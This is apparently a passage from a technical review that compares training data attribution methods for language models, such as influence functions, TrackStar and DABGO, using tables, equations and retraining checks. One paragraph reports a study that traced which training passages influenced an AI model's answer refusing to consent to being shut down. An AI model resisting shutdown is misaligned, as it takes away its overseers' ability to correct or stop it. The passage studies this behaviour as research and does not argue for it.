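| Sentence transformations | DataInf | 0.997 | 0.244 |
| Arithmetic, with reasoning | Grad-Dot | 0.258 | 0.851 |
| Arithmetic, with reasoning | DataInf | 0.996 | 0.852 |

With the larger model, Grad-Dot does well on the first dataset and badly on the second. The results are reversed with the smaller model. Model size, training settings and the sign of the influence may all contribute to these differences. Kwon and colleagues rank the most helpful examples first, whereas *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* treats a larger absolute value as greater influence. If its ranking used absolute values, strongly harmful examples would also rank near the top, and many of those probably belong to other classes.

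*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* calls its version of the identical class test "data classification" and applies it to three fine-tuning collections. The label is one of 66 language tasks in FLAN, one of 12 source datasets in Tulu, and safe or unsafe in SafeRLHF. The rationale for the SafeRLHF label is that harmful training data is more likely to lead to harmful outputs.

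The paper's own method, AirRep, starts from GTE-Small, a general text-embedding model that turns a text into a vector, and adjusts the vectors to predict the results of actual training runs. For these runs, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model on each of 10,000 random sets of 1,000 examples. AirRep learns to rank the sets by the resulting models' loss on a given text, without class labels. The comparison also includes LoGra, an influence function computed on compressed gradients and scaled to unit length. The table lists each method's class accuracy and linear datamodeling score (LDS).

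| Method | FLAN, class | FLAN, LDS | Tulu, class | Tulu, LDS | SafeRLHF, class | SafeRLHF, LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra, 1,152 dimensions | 71.6% | 0.133 | 76.6% | 0.102 | 78.0% | 0.248 |
| LoGra, 18,432 dimensions | 85.4% | 0.198 | 86.0% | 0.149 | 83.2% | 0.268 |
| GTE-Small | 50.6% | 0.009 | 76.6% | 0.011 | 90.6% | 0.268 |
| AirRep | 86.4% | 0.211 | 88.2% | 0.151 | 87.2% | 0.461 |

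On SafeRLHF, GTE-Small matches the safety label more often than AirRep but is much worse at predicting the outputs of retrained models. The paper suggests that AirRep trails on the label because the conversations it was trained on contain no harmful content. On Tulu, GTE-Small and the smaller LoGra have the same class accuracy, although LoGra's LDS is nine times as high. GTE-Small doesn't use the fine-tuned model, so it can find the right source dataset three times out of four while predicting almost nothing about the data's effect. On both FLAN and Tulu, AirRep ranks first and the larger LoGra second by either measure.

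### The case against influence functions

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* concludes that influence functions perform poorly on language models in most settings. For class attribution, that conclusion depends on the assumption that training examples of the same class are the most influential, which the paper introduces with "we expect".

The classes in Grammars and MathQA give reasons to doubt label agreement as a test. In Grammars, removing every vowel from a sentence and replacing every vowel with an asterisk are separate classes, but both require the model to recognize vowels, so an example of one could plausibly help with the other. In MathQA, three of the ten classes have the same solution, multiplying two numbers, and differ only in whether the story is about reading hours, a garden or savings. The problems within each class are also nearly identical, so leaving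 out any one of the 90 problems may have almost no effect, even if the class matters as a group.

The choice of methods also matters. Grad-Dot, LiSSA and DataInf are all dot products, and the paper does not test versions that scale gradients to equal length, which often helped in Hanawa and colleagues' experiments. LoGra includes this scaling and identifies the correct task out of 66 for 85% of test examples, though on different data and models.

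The researchers ran a second experiment to show that the selected examples are influential. For each method, they pooled the training examples ranked highest for the validation inputs, fine-tuned a new model on that subset alone, and measured its accuracy. On Emotion and Grammars, the subsets from representation similarity produced more accurate models than those from the influence methods. On MathQA, every subset did about as well as the full training set.

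A label lookup would probably do well in this experiment too. If it picked a random same-class example for each validation input, the pooled subset would cover all the classes in the right proportions. Tailor and colleagues found that balance across classes can improve such a model substantially. But a balanced subset might not contain the examples that caused the original predictions. Removing each method's top examples from the full training set and retraining would be more informative.

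The evidence on harmful training data is stronger, because the paper includes a test of what caused the behaviour. Llama2-7b gave harmful answers to 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on benign examples alone, and to 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture that included harmful examples. The harmful examples as a group clearly caused the increase, so it is hard to defend a method that ranks a benign example first for a harmful answer.

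When 20 training examples were harmful and 230 were benign, DataInf ranked a harmful one first for 7.3% of inputs on Llama2-7b and 10.0% on Mistral-7b, close to the 8% expected by chance. For an answer about insider trading, its top example was a request for ways to recycle paper. Representation similarity ranked a harmful example first for 97.7% of inputs on Llama2-7b and 96.0% on Mistral-7b. When half the examples were harmful, DataInf ranked one first for 92.5% of inputs on both models, so an evaluation on evenly mixed data could miss its poor performance when harmful examples are rare.

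The paper's explanations for these failures are less convincing. One is that damping turns the inverse Hessian into a multiple of the identity matrix when the Hessian has low rank, which would reduce the influence function to Grad-Dot. That fits the nearly identical scores of LiSSA and Grad-Dot. But low rank alone doesn't make the damped inverse a multiple of the identity, because it equals $1/(h + \lambda)$ in a direction where the loss has curvature $h$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this is 10 in a flat direction and about 0.1 in a direction with $h = 10$.

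Another explanation is that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on benign data and on harmful data moved the parameters by about the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. However, the influence function multiplies the shift in parameters by the test gradient rather than measuring its length, so two shifts of the same length can have opposite effects on the test loss.

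The paper also reports that the accuracy of gradient-based methods was unstable during fine-tuning, while representation similarity stayed reliable. Together with the harmful-data results, this is a good reason to check unnormalized influence estimates for LoRA models before trusting them, but not enough reason to dismiss influence functions for language models altogether.

### Texts that state a fact and texts that change the model

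Fact tracing searches for the training texts that led a model to produce a fact. Under its usual measures, a text is relevant if it states the fact, so the fact plays the role that the class label plays in the identical class test. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested whether the texts that state a fact are also the ones that most affect the model.

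They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages, and chose 5,415 facts, such as the country in which Carleton College is located. For each fact, they ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, and then all of C4. They compared keyword search and text embeddings with their own gradient-based method, TrackStar. TrackStar represents a text $z$ by the vector

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2} \, P \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \ell(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

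and scores a training text by the cosine between its vector and the query's. $V$ is an estimate of each parameter's typical squared gradient, and dividing by its square root keeps a few parameters from dominating. $P$ is a random projection that compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers. $R$ plays the part of the Hessian. The researchers estimate it partly from the queries themselves, so that it also reduces the weight of directions common to all of them, such as those produced by the wording of the prompt.

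The keyword search is BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model. The embedding model is Gecko.

On average, only 2.5 of the Wikipedia sentences state a given fact, so a strict top-10 test would be impossible to pass for most facts. Chang and colleagues use the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) instead. A fact scores 1/4 if the first text that states it is ranked fourth, and the MRR is the average score over all facts.

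They measure the effect on the model with the tail-patch score. Starting from the finished model, they take one training step on a single retrieved text and record the change in the probability of the correct answer. If $\theta_j$ denotes the parameters after a step on the text at rank $j$, the score for a prompt $x$ with answer $y$ is

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left[ \, p(y \mid x; \theta_j) - p(y \mid x; \theta) \, \right],$$

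with $k = 10$ in the main results. Each step starts again from the original parameters.

| Method | Wikipedia, MRR | Wikipedia, tail-patch | C4, MRR | C4, tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Sentences annotated as stating the fact | | +0.52% | | |

BM25 is much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's choices raises the probability of the answer more than twice as much as training on BM25's. TrackStar's choices also have a larger effect than the sentences annotated as stating the fact. A text that agrees with the answer can therefore have less effect on the model than one that doesn't.

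Normalization matters here as it does for classifiers. Without $R$ or scaling to equal length, the gradient method had an MRR of 0.003 and a tail-patch score of +0.04% on C4. Scaling alone raised these to 0.252 and +1.95%.

Many of TrackStar's top texts partly match the fact. For the claim that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, its top result was a biography of a professor named Alemayehu Mariam. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may guess from the association between names and nationalities. Other results are unrelated to the fact, such as the top result for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit, a podcast about comics and the film *Happy Gilmore*. As models grew larger and trained for longer, TrackStar found more texts that state the fact, but some of its top results still did not.

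A fact can be an ambiguous label. A model that calls Ricky Gervais an actor is marked wrong if the dataset lists him only as a comedian. For the 1,592 facts that the model got wrong, the retrieved passages supported 28.5% of its answers, often because they were alternative correct answers. On C4, another language model labels which passages state a fact, and a manual check found false positives in 13% of cases and false negatives in 11%.

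The tail-patch score measures what one more training step would do, so a text that taught the model a fact early in training may no longer have any effect. If the model already gives the answer a probability of 0.99, no text can raise it by more than 0.01. The score is also similar to what gradient methods estimate, since Grad-Dot predicts the effect of a single step. This gives TrackStar an advantage over BM25, much as the dependence on labels helps Grad-Cos on the identical class test.

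### Text without a reference passage

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) study whole sentences that a model has written. They argue that such a sentence may combine facts and style from many sources, so no single passage can serve as the correct answer. Their method, DABGO, trains one copy of the model to make the generated text more likely and another to make it less likely, then ranks training texts by how much their loss differs between the copies.

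They evaluate it with a variant of the tail-patch score. It takes one step on all $k$ texts together and measures the relative change in the likelihood $\pi$ of the generated text $\hat{x}$, whatever its direction:

$$\tau_k = \frac{\left| \pi_{\theta}(\hat{x}) - \pi_{\theta_k}(\hat{x}) \right|}{\pi_{\theta}(\hat{x})} .$$

BM25 and TrackStar rank in the opposite order from the earlier results for a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts. The table also gives results for a model trained on old books, where the generated text continues a sentence from a particular author.

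| Method | Wikipedia, $k = 1$ | Wikipedia, $k = 10$ | Books, $k = 1$ | Books, $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random texts | 1.6% | 8.8% | 42.9% | 50.0% |
| BM25 | 159.1% | 57.0% | 75.7% | 103.0% |
| TrackStar | 3.9% | 8.9% | 61.7% | 56.2% |
| Gecko | 43.5% | 29.9% | 127.5% | 215.8% |
| DABGO | 133.8% | 77.7% | 98.3% | 355.1% |

Several differences could explain the reversal. The generated sentences often share whole phrases with the training texts, which suits keyword search. This version of TrackStar leaves out the part of $R$ that depends on the queries. The likelihood of a sentence is the product of its words' probabilities, so small changes compound. If each of 25 words becomes 4% more likely, the sentence becomes 167% more likely. Chang and colleagues instead measured the probability of a short answer and counted only increases as success.

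Another drawback of the absolute value is that it counts a text that makes the output much less likely as evidence for the attribution. For the book model, even a random text changes the likelihood by 43%. Berdoz and colleagues therefore retrained the model without the top 20, 50 or 100 texts. Removing the texts ranked highest by DABGO consistently raised the loss on the generated text the most. This is the right kind of check, but it covered only four generated texts.

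Surface labels are harder to use with larger models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) looked for the training passages that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared short phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top 20 included a story about a man close to death in a desert. The story shares the answer's theme of survival, but few evaluators would have given the two texts the same label in advance. Grosse and colleagues did not retrain the model without the story to confirm its effect.

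### Removing a property and retraining

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) check where a model learned something before they ask whether influence functions can find the source. They choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, then train one model on the whole corpus and another on only the texts without that property. They analyze only the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong. The difference on these items is direct evidence that the removed texts mattered as a group.

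The models follow the design of GPT-2, an early language model, and the largest trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar item pairs a correct sentence $s^+$ with an incorrect one $s^-$, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". If $I(z, s)$ is the influence of training text $z$ on sentence $s$, the ranking uses the difference

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-) ,$$

which cancels any influence that the two sentences share. The researchers compare Grad-Cos on compressed gradients, a version of TrackStar, and K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian one layer at a time. They report precision at 10, which is the label share at 10 with the property in place of the label.

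| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, property removed | Best precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on a mixed corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
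| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

For facts, these rates are well above chance, which is low because few sentences match. If 1,000 of 5 million sentences match a fact, random retrieval has a precision of 0.02%. But most of the top ten texts for a fact or a reflexive lack the property, even though removing the texts that have it changed the model's answer.

Some of the other texts are probably relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain a reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mention only one of the two entities, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mention both. To remove a fact, Sindlinger and colleagues also deleted sentences that mention only one of its entities, unless that entity was very common, but they counted only sentences with both entities as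 hits. Some of the apparent misses are therefore among the texts whose removal changed the answer, so the precision for facts understates recovery of those texts.

Sindlinger and colleagues did not test the effect of removing the non-matching texts, but they cite concurrent work by Dai and colleagues (2026) that did so for 15 grammatical phenomena. Removing the most influential sentences that lacked the target construction lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences, so texts that don't match a property can still help a model learn it.

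Other top results look like side effects of the method. For the Wikipedia model, 22% of the sentences had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. The cosine therefore reduces the problem of long gradients but favours fragments.

BM25 has a precision of 100% on reflexives, while K-FAC, the best influence method, reaches 30%. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun, so keyword search only has to find that word. A method can therefore achieve high recovery without any information about the model, even when retraining has confirmed where the model learned the property.

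The verification also has limits. Each condition has only one training run, and some grammar items qualify by luck because a model with no relevant knowledge prefers the correct sentence about half the time. Verification is weak for the construction with the highest precision, since accuracy stayed at 91.3% after its removal, perhaps because the filter missed some instances.
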